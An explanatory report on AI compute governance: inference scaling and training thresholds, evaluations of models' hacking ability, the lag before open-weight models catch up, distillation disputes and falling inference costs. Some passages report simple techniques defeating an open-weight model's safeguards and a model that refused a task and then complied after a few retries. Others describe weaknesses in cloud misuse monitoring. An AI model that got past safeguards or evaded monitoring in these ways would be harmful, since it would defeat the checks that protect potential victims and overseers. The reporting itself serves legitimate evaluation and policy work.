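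*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is the most detailed defence of thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the proposal would have a serious problem if longer reasoning could give smaller models the capabilities the ban is meant to prevent. Ruiloba Portilla's conclusions are not necessarily MIRI's.

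Ruiloba Portilla compared public test results for models of different sizes and found that scores flattened out in every period studied. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of inference tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the larger ones reached with about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times more inference to compensate, although the token counts in this example differ by a factor of only 14.

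The higher figure nearly matches Ord's rule of thumb. If each tenfold reduction in training takes 25 times more inference to make up, a thousandfold reduction would take about 16,000 times more, close to the 10,000 in his example. The two sources therefore agree on how much extra inference is needed to replace training, but disagree about how far a small model can keep making up the difference this way.

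Running a smaller model for longer may not help much on difficult work. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train, and on a test of scientific programming it gained five times as much from each additional token. The smaller model gained more on some easier tests.

These results probably understate what inference can do because they count tokens instead of compute, and a larger model needs more compute for each token. If the larger models on GPQA Diamond had three times as many active parameters, the smaller ones would have used 14 times as many tokens but less than five times as much compute. The analysis also leaves out running a model many times and keeping the best answer.

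A plateau can also result from how people run the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, far more than usual for most of the tests. When a model's working record grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue. In the main experiment, a model could also submit up to 999 answers. Scores on tests of mathematics, computer tasks and expert knowledge kept rising well past the usual budgets, but on a medical test every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus did occur in the public test runs, but they are weak evidence about what a determined user could achieve.

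Thresholds can still pick out the models that deserve the closest attention, since the most heavily trained ones also benefit from more inference. Ord wants to keep them and suggests that a law could also cover models above 10^24 FLOP that have had extra training in long reasoning, but he admits that this would make the threshold less clear, and clarity is its main virtue. Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about inference during training, because developers increasingly build small models that are cheap to run, and cheap inference makes it easier to produce training data for the next model. Outsiders can't see whether companies are repeating that cycle as AlphaGo Zero did.

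### The exception for a few valuable answers

Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few very good answers, such as those trying to learn how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. They can afford a lot of inference on each question, and inference scaling increases the number of models that could help them.

If an answer that normally needs 10,000 tokens used 10,000 times as much inference, it would take 100 million tokens. Sixty-four chips running 600 copies of a model like Kimi K3 could generate that many in about an hour, for around $130 in rental. A company that wanted a million such answers a day would pay about $130 million a day. Running costs could therefore become too high for a business long before they became too high for an attacker who needs only a few answers.

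The calculation assumes that the user can divide the work among many copies. A single chain of reasoning that long would take 23 days. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most with questions that a model can answer without tools, and least with tasks where each step changes the situation for the next. Breaking into a computer network is closer to the second kind, so an attacker might have to wait for a long run but could use far fewer chips.

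This exception matters most for older and smaller open-weight models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cite a method that combines many attempts into better ones. It let a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. They warn that malicious users could use such models instead of trying to get past a closed model's safeguards. They acknowledge the objection that the underlying model still limits what inference can achieve, and that many of the most impressive demonstrations have used models at or near the frontier. They answer that more people will be able to reach a dangerous level of capability even if the best results still come from the best models.

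The danger may be greater for hacking than for biology. Inference scaling works best when a model can check its own work, according to *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its research. A model can run an attack on a test computer and immediately see whether it worked. Someone trying to make a pathogen would have to test a model's suggestions in a laboratory, which takes time, equipment and skill. In the institute's main set of hacking tests, about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and none of the models it tested could complete a longer simulated attack with fewer than 30 million.

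### Whether falling costs remove the limit

Jean-Stanislas Denain argued in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that high running costs are likely to be temporary. He was answering a later post by Ord, which argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so users have to keep paying for long outputs to get the benefit. Denain agreed with much of this but pointed out that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, newer models need fewer tokens, and chips improve. His argument also applies to stolen weights.

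If the first AI able to do a certain job costs $50,000 per run, a tenfold annual fall would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At Denain's range of rates, falling prices would offset a hundredfold increase in running costs in two to three years, and a 10,000-fold increase in four to six. High running costs could still limit what people do with the newest capabilities, but any fixed capability would become affordable.

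Denain says the fall in running costs might slow because models below a certain size may never be good general-purpose agents, and because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than in real use. Ord expects costs to stop falling eventually, and told 80,000 Hours that this could happen while the best systems were still too expensive for almost any task. Neither can say how low costs will go. But costs may not need to fall much further for someone who needs only a few answers.

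A temporary limit could still help people prepare. If a new capability costs $10,000 an hour at first, few criminals will use it, but a government or a safety researcher can pay to study it. If the price fell tenfold each year, they would see the capability about three years before it cost $10 an hour. Ord suggested that even a system costing $1 million an hour might be worth running for a six-hour demonstration at the United Nations. The high early price would lengthen what Toner calls the adaptation buffer without anyone restricting access, as long as the developer told outsiders that the capability existed.

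Bills can also rise without a model becoming less efficient. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt separates spending more on the same task from taking on a larger one. Suppose a programmer earns $100 an hour, and an AI does an hour of the programmer's work for $5. If a later model does a task that would take the programmer forty hours, and charges $200, the bill is forty times higher but still 5% of what the programmer would earn for the same work.

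AISI's results suggest that this accounts for part of the increase. In hacking and software engineering, the compute an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An attacker would pay more for a long operation than a short one, but would also save more by not hiring experts. The weights lose much of their value only if running the model becomes expensive compared with the alternatives.

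### Testing models at an attacker's budget

If a model's performance depends on how much someone spends on inference, a safety test with a small budget can miss a dangerous ability. In a lecture for Stanford CS224R (2026), Noam Brown of OpenAI said that safety tests typically cost less than $100 to run, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million, which is more than 100,000 times as much.

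AISI estimated the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the models' budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about two hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a regulator that kept testing with the same small budget would underestimate each generation by more than the last.

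Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, proposes plotting a model's performance against the compute used to run it, instead of reporting a single score. Which part of the curve matters to a regulator depends on who might misuse the model. Goemans and colleagues recommend asking what someone with given resources could get from the model in a given time. A test for misuse by ordinary criminals might then stop at a few thousand dollars of compute, while a test for misuse by state hackers would have to spend much more.

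The most expensive tests will be hard to repeat for every model, and some could take months. AISI is trying to predict the results of large-budget tests from cheaper runs, but how well this works is not yet clear. A prediction based on a smooth curve could miss an ability that appears suddenly at a high budget.

Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies three gaps in current rules and offers a reform for each. It proposes adding tests at several budgets to the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. According to Ord, the code already requires developers to account for inference compute.

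| Gap | Proposed reform |
|---|---|
| A model below the training threshold can match the frontier by using more inference | Developers declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for each call to the model |
| Tests at one fixed budget miss abilities that appear at higher ones | Developers test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget they will offer |
| Auditors may not see a model's reasoning, or may see reasoning that does not explain its answer | Developers keep full records of the reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request |

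The example for the first gap is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. It is good evidence that a model below the European threshold can be highly capable. It is weaker evidence of how much of that capability came from inference, since o1 also reasons at length and DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently.

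Testing at several budgets is probably the most useful of the three reforms. A limit on each call does not limit a whole task, because an agent may call the model hundreds of times, as Caparelli Piochi points out. Records of reasoning are useful only if they reflect how the model reached its answer, and *The Inference Gap* acknowledges that visible reasoning does not reliably do this.

The developer of an open-weight model can recommend a budget but cannot enforce it. Testers would also have to allow for falling costs. At Denain's rates, an attack that needs $10 million of inference today would cost between $10,000 and $80,000 in three years, and people would still have the same weights. An expensive test before release would therefore show roughly what attackers with much less money could do later.

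### Watching the chips that run models

If Ord is right, controls on chips would become more important, because anyone who has a model's weights still needs chips to run it. But governments would find the chips used for inference harder to monitor. Training usually takes place in one large data centre because the chips have to exchange data constantly, while developers can spread inference over many sites, particularly when they run separate attempts in parallel. Ord therefore expects identity checks on cloud customers, monitoring of data centres and export controls on chips to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI.

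Chip-level monitoring has a similar weakness, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that most proposed methods are meant for training. Software can currently tell training from inference by the pattern of computation, but that may become harder as the two grow more alike. Even a perfect classifier would show only that a chip was running a model, not what the user was asking it to do. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that could run models but not train them, but a thief who already had a model's weights could still run it on such chips.

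Goemans and colleagues describe three ways cloud companies could look for misuse: verifying who their customers are, scanning some activity for signs of dangerous work, and looking for unusual spikes in inference. Each has problems with privacy, cost or accuracy. A customer who rents bare chips may not let the cloud company see the text, and a large bill for inference may look like ordinary business. The researchers think the signals would work better together. A spike in usage combined with a warning from a classifier could justify a closer look, unless the customer had already shown a legitimate reason for the work.

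*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a broader survey, rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. However, the rating measures whether the technology exists, not whether it would stop someone trying to evade it. Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings also cover only models that run on large commercial services, so they do not apply to a group running downloaded weights on its own chips.

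## How long a capability stays with its creator

Chips only limit people who have a model worth running, and there are four ways to get one that matches a frontier model. Someone can steal the frontier model's weights, or its developer can publish them. A rival can use distillation, training its own model on the frontier model's answers, or reach the same level through independent research.

Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights gets the whole model at once. Distillation and independent training produce a different model with some or all of the same abilities, usually months later. Most of the evidence on timing concerns the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. For misuse, this lag matters more than the time a rival company takes to catch up, because a rival that keeps its own weights closed can still monitor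 its users.

### Stealing or publishing the weights

Stealing a model costs money, but RAND's rough estimates of the budgets of criminals and ordinary state operations are a small fraction of the cost of training. A thief who got in early could also have the model before its developer announced it. No theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer might not notice a careful copy, and would have commercial reasons to keep quiet if it noticed.

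Lesser thefts and leaks have happened. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking the company's AI secrets and passing them to two firms in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The charges concerned the design of Google's AI computing systems, not a model's weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them on a public forum. The leak probably made little difference, because LLaMA was not a frontier model and Meta chose to publish its successors. But it shows how weights can leak once many people outside the company have them.

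A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its monopoly on selling the model, because everyone else can then get it for the cost of a download. Companies at the frontier have the most to lose by publishing, so most open-weight releases come from companies slightly behind it. One exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published in July 2024. Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model of the time, and open models had no lag behind closed ones until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later.

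A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still choose when to release them. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai warned on 14 August 2026 that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

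The delay seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the published model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but one would expect simple techniques to get past the safeguards of any open-weight model.

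### Training a rival model independently

A company that wants a capability without copying anything has to pay for its own training, but the price falls every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines cheaper hardware and better training methods into a single quantity, compute efficiency, which is roughly how much performance a developer gets per dollar of computing. When compute efficiency rises, more developers can afford to reach any given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level with the money it already has (the performance effect).

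The time until a developer can afford a capability depends on how far the price has to fall and how quickly it is falling:

years to wait = log(cost today ÷ developer's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose a capability costs $100 million today and the cost falls threefold a year, close to the rate that Mosaic's claim implied for GPT-3. After about 2.1 years it will cost $10 million, and a start-up with one good funding round could train such a model. After about 4.2 years it will cost $1 million, and a university department might train one.

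A company that still spends $100 million on training after 2.1 years gets a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start. Leaders therefore stay ahead even as their old capabilities spread, and they will usually encounter new dangers first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that leaders should test their models for emerging risks and share what they learn, and that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available. For a fixed capability, though, the leader's continuing advantage may not help defenders much, as Project Glasswing's backlog of unfixed flaws suggests.

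Followers have caught up much faster than a threefold yearly gain would allow. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scored 148. Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier, scored 147, but Epoch estimates that it took about 86 times as much compute to train. At a threefold gain each year, making up that difference would take about four years.

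The comparison with Grok 4 makes Moonshot look better than it should, because Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative and xAI seems to have used its compute inefficiently. OpenAI's GPT-5 took an estimated 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored 150. Even a gap that size should take more than two years to close, but Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months.

Followers have advantages that the simple calculation leaves out. Besides skipping experiments that others have already run, they can hire people from the leading companies and distil those companies' models. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, the final training run for Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $6 million. If that was the same share of Moonshot's research computing as final runs were at MiniMax and Z.ai, all of that computing would have cost about $25 million to $50 million. That is still far too much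 for a criminal gang, so the groups that most worry governments will probably depend on others publishing a model.

A leading AI company can independently match a rival's new capability within weeks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen from both models. Anthropic had announced its model only 16 days before OpenAI's release and had shown it only to selected partners, so OpenAI can hardly have copied it. The two companies were still close in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index.

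### AISI's study of hacking ability

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most detailed public measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in a dangerous capability. It covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which AISI chose because each was a candidate for the most capable at hacking when it came out. For each, AISI looked for closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between release dates.

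The institute used 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography or working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Eighteen needed only a technical background, 25 needed one to three years' experience in security, 19 three to ten years, and eight more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

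At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched the same closed models as before. The last section's warning about small test budgets therefore matters less here, at least for comparing one model with another.

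Separate tasks cannot show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In tests on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier for hacking even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from narrow tasks because it has few simulated networks to test with. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track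 of a long plan.

Together, the two kinds of test give a lag of four to seven months. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably shortened, but this is not certain because the ranges overlap and the new one is based on two models.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use at their developers' advertised prices. An attempt on the simulated network that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so these are not the amounts it paid.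 V4-Pro's attempts on the network were the cheapest, but it got less far.

Neither model's safeguards interfered much. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering a program, but complied after a few more tries.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But its simulated networks have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. The study covers only hacking, and the lag for help with biological weapons could be longer or shorter.

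### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model in between. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the weights did.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
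|---|---|---|---|
| Score for building attacks on known browser flaws | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws out of 41 for which the model could run any code it chose | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached out of 32 on the simulated network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The flaws in the first two rows come from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The most serious outcome is the attacker running any code they choose, because this can give them control of the target. The 76% average for the US models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

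Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier on every measure but clearly ahead of the leading open-weight model of a month earlier. It completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network.

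A success rate of one in ten is poor for a product but may be enough for an attacker with many targets. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But the rate comes from only ten runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Failed attempts against a real company might also alert somebody.

The institutes call the results preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the browser test alone. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

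Switching off the safeguards makes sense for comparing ability, but it makes the measured gap wider than the one a criminal faces. A customer who asks Fable 5 for help with an attack should get a refusal or an answer from an older model. Someone with Kimi K3's weights can use everything the model can do, so the open-weight model may already be the best tool available to a criminal.

### Why the measurements differ

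Other researchers have measured the lag with different tests and rules. Epoch AI uses its general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. An analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

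| What was measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 to 3.5 |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 |
| General ability, GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) | 6 |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Hacking, 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 |
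| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) | 4 |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 |

The estimated lag depends most on the choice of benchmark. Public questions can end up in a model's training text, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for public ones. If so, the lag for ordinary work may be closer to eight to ten months than to three or four. But part of the gap on private benchmarks could come from how the models are tested. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

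The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the older closed model isn't significantly better, allowing for uncertainty in both scores. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag for 2026 rose from four months to six. That two-month increase is larger than the difference between Epoch's figures for 2025 and 2026.

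Some researchers measure an open-weight model's lag from the day it is released, and others measure it from today. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December because no better open-weight model had replaced it. The choice of date may explain part of the difference between AISI's and Epoch's estimates for hacking. Mantell and Stewart describe GLM-5.3 as level with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", counting from October. If Z.ai published the weights at the end of August as planned, the lag on that day would have been about five months, well within AISI's range.

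All of these measurements start from a closed model's release, but the developer has the capability earlier. It may spend weeks testing a finished model or keep its best one for internal use, and Epoch AI warns that this makes its estimates too low. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a researcher who counts only models on general sale would start measuring about nine weeks late, when Fable 5 came out. Secrecy lengthens the time a capability stays with its creator, but outsiders can't use the extra time to prepare unless the developer tells them what is coming.

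Researchers also differ in how much effort they put into getting good results from each model. Allowing more tokens, improving the supporting software or adjusting the prompts for a few days can all raise a score. Developers do this work for their own models, while an outside tester may run an unfamiliar open-weight model with standard settings. An attacker with one model and plenty of time would do more than that tester to improve its results.

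The table does not establish whether hacking ability spreads more slowly or more quickly than general ability. Epoch's figures suggest that it spreads more slowly, but CAISI's suggest the opposite, since CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in general ability and with Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in hacking. The trend is also unclear. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025, while the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The safest reading is that the lag has stayed between three and ten months for several years.

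#### Predicting the next lag

The table includes only capabilities that an open-weight model has already matched. The lag for any other capability can't be measured yet, so a series of short lags may hide a capability that is proving much harder to copy. In July, AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

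In June, Anthropic expected many companies to reach the level of Mythos Preview between December 2026 and June 2027. At least one seems to have come close well before then. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks on its own, and that models with similar capabilities had "now arrived". Anthropic has an interest in stressing the danger of a rival's unguarded model, but Epoch AI, which has no model to sell, found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update (*Open-weight models*).

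The best available estimate for planning defences against hacking is that a capability appears in an open-weight model four to seven months after it is first released. This delay is the core of what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. Planning for four months makes sense, because a hospital loses little by fixing its security flaws three months early but is exposed to anyone with the model's weights if it fixes them three months late.

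There is a second delay before a capability reaches consumer hardware, because the leading open-weight models need a rack of expensive chips. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Epoch used general benchmarks, which tend to overstate how well small models do real work. If the same lag held for hacking, an ability that appeared in a closed model in April 2026 would run on a gaming computer by about April 2027.

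### The dispute over distillation

Developers routinely distil their own large models into small ones that work nearly as well. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Such a company buys access like any other customer and collects the answers to large numbers of requests. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $250,000, about a two-thousandth of the cost of training Grok 4. The company would still have to pay to train its own model on those answers.

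On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of requests. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew.

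Axios reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had both complained of large distillation campaigns earlier in the year. The White House made a similar charge that month. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable.

China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry was responding to the accusation about Kimi K3 and to American threats of investigations and sanctions. Beijing also rejected the September advisory the day after it appeared (Associated Press, 2026).

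DeepSeek had earlier said that it trained its V3 model on naturally occurring text from the web and had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. It could still have used such text unintentionally, because the web contains a lot of text that people have copied from ChatGPT. When a State Department cable repeated the accusation before the advisory, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

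#### How much it shortens the lag

In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. An American developer's records could support the claim that a buyer collected billions of tokens, but they can't show what the buyer did with the answers or how much its model improved.

Ten billion tokens is less than 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training run, so distilled answers can't have supplied most of what these models learned. But they could matter a lot in later training, when a developer uses far fewer, good examples to teach a model to reason, write programs and work as an agent. These examples are expensive to produce without a strong model to copy.

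The timing limits what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. The public could use Fable 5 for about three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had access some other way, it had about 18 days, enough to refine a nearly finished model but not to build one. It could have distilled older Claude models for much longer.

A developer's safeguards against misuse may also slow the spread of the abilities they block to other models. Kimi K3 provides some indirect evidence. By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind in general ability when Moonshot published the weights, level with GPT-5.5, but it was far behind the leading US models at hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a company training a model on Claude's answers would collect plenty of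 programming and general knowledge but few examples of serious attacks.

GLM-5.3 complicates that explanation. The agencies accuse its developer, Z.ai, of distillation too, and GLM-5.3 became strong at building attacks within weeks of Kimi K3's weak results. Z.ai could not have bought access to Mythos Preview, which was never on general sale. It may have distilled a less guarded American model, or it may have trained the skill itself, since a program can check whether an attack on a test computer worked. If Z.ai trained the skill itself, blocking distillation would not have kept the ability from spreading.

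Comparing countries doesn't show how much distillation matters either. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, and the best Chinese one was 93 days behind. If Amazon did not distil its competitors' models and Moonshot did, distillation might account for some of the 84-day difference. But Amazon may also have spent less on Ergo, started later or made worse choices. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the disputed answers, which only the accused companies could do for the models in question.

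## Whether running costs limit the harm

Once people can download a model with a dangerous ability, their main remaining expense is running it. Ord's argument depends on that expense staying high. Three prices can be used to measure it, and they have moved in different directions, so whether it stays high depends on which one is used.

The price per token is what a company charges for a given amount of text. The price of a fixed capability is the least anyone has to pay for a result of a given quality, such as 75% on a particular exam. The cost of a frontier task is how much it costs to get the best result any model can produce at the time.

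The number of tokens links the first price to the other two:

cost of a task = tokens used × price per token

A newer model can cost more per token and still do a job for less. In his reply to Ord for Epoch AI, Denain gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. To score roughly 27%, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the total bill fell by about two thirds.

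The cost of a frontier task can rise even as the price of inference falls. Suppose the price falls tenfold, but beating the previous record takes a hundred times as much inference. Repeating the old record then costs a tenth of what it did, while setting the new one costs ten times what the old one originally did. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, use a similar example to explain why both trends appear in their data.

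The price of a fixed capability falls much faster than the price per token, because cheap models also keep getting better. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked list prices per token from 2020 to 2026 and found that they halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Flagship prices showed almost no steady decline, partly because Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a flagship that became much cheaper would move to another group.

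### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

In March 2025 Epoch AI published a study of how quickly the price of matching well-known models' benchmark scores had fallen over three years. It used six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and users' preferences between chatbots. The rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored higher for 12 cents.

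Epoch warned that the fastest price drops had come in the last year of the study and might not continue. The study also compared prices per token, which understates the cost of using newer models if they wrote much more before answering. Denain later said the study was not ideal evidence, both for this reason and because developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

Gundlach and colleagues counted the tokens. They collected the lowest available prices from old copies of the website Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch's tests. This gave the cost of taking the whole test. For GPQA Diamond they had 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted an equation of this form:

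log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + c × time

The last coefficient, c, measures how cost changes over time for models with the same score. The researchers focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score, since a sensible buyer would choose among those. For these models, the cost fell by a factor of roughly five to ten each year.

To find out why, they looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can host one, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. The researchers treated a faster fall among closed models as a sign of shrinking profit margins. They also assumed that hardware costs fell by 30% a year, and attributed the rest to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data, distillation and more efficient designs. Their estimates for two benchmarks imply this split:

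| Source of the yearly fall | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (Mock AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| All three multiplied | 5.3× | 11.7× |

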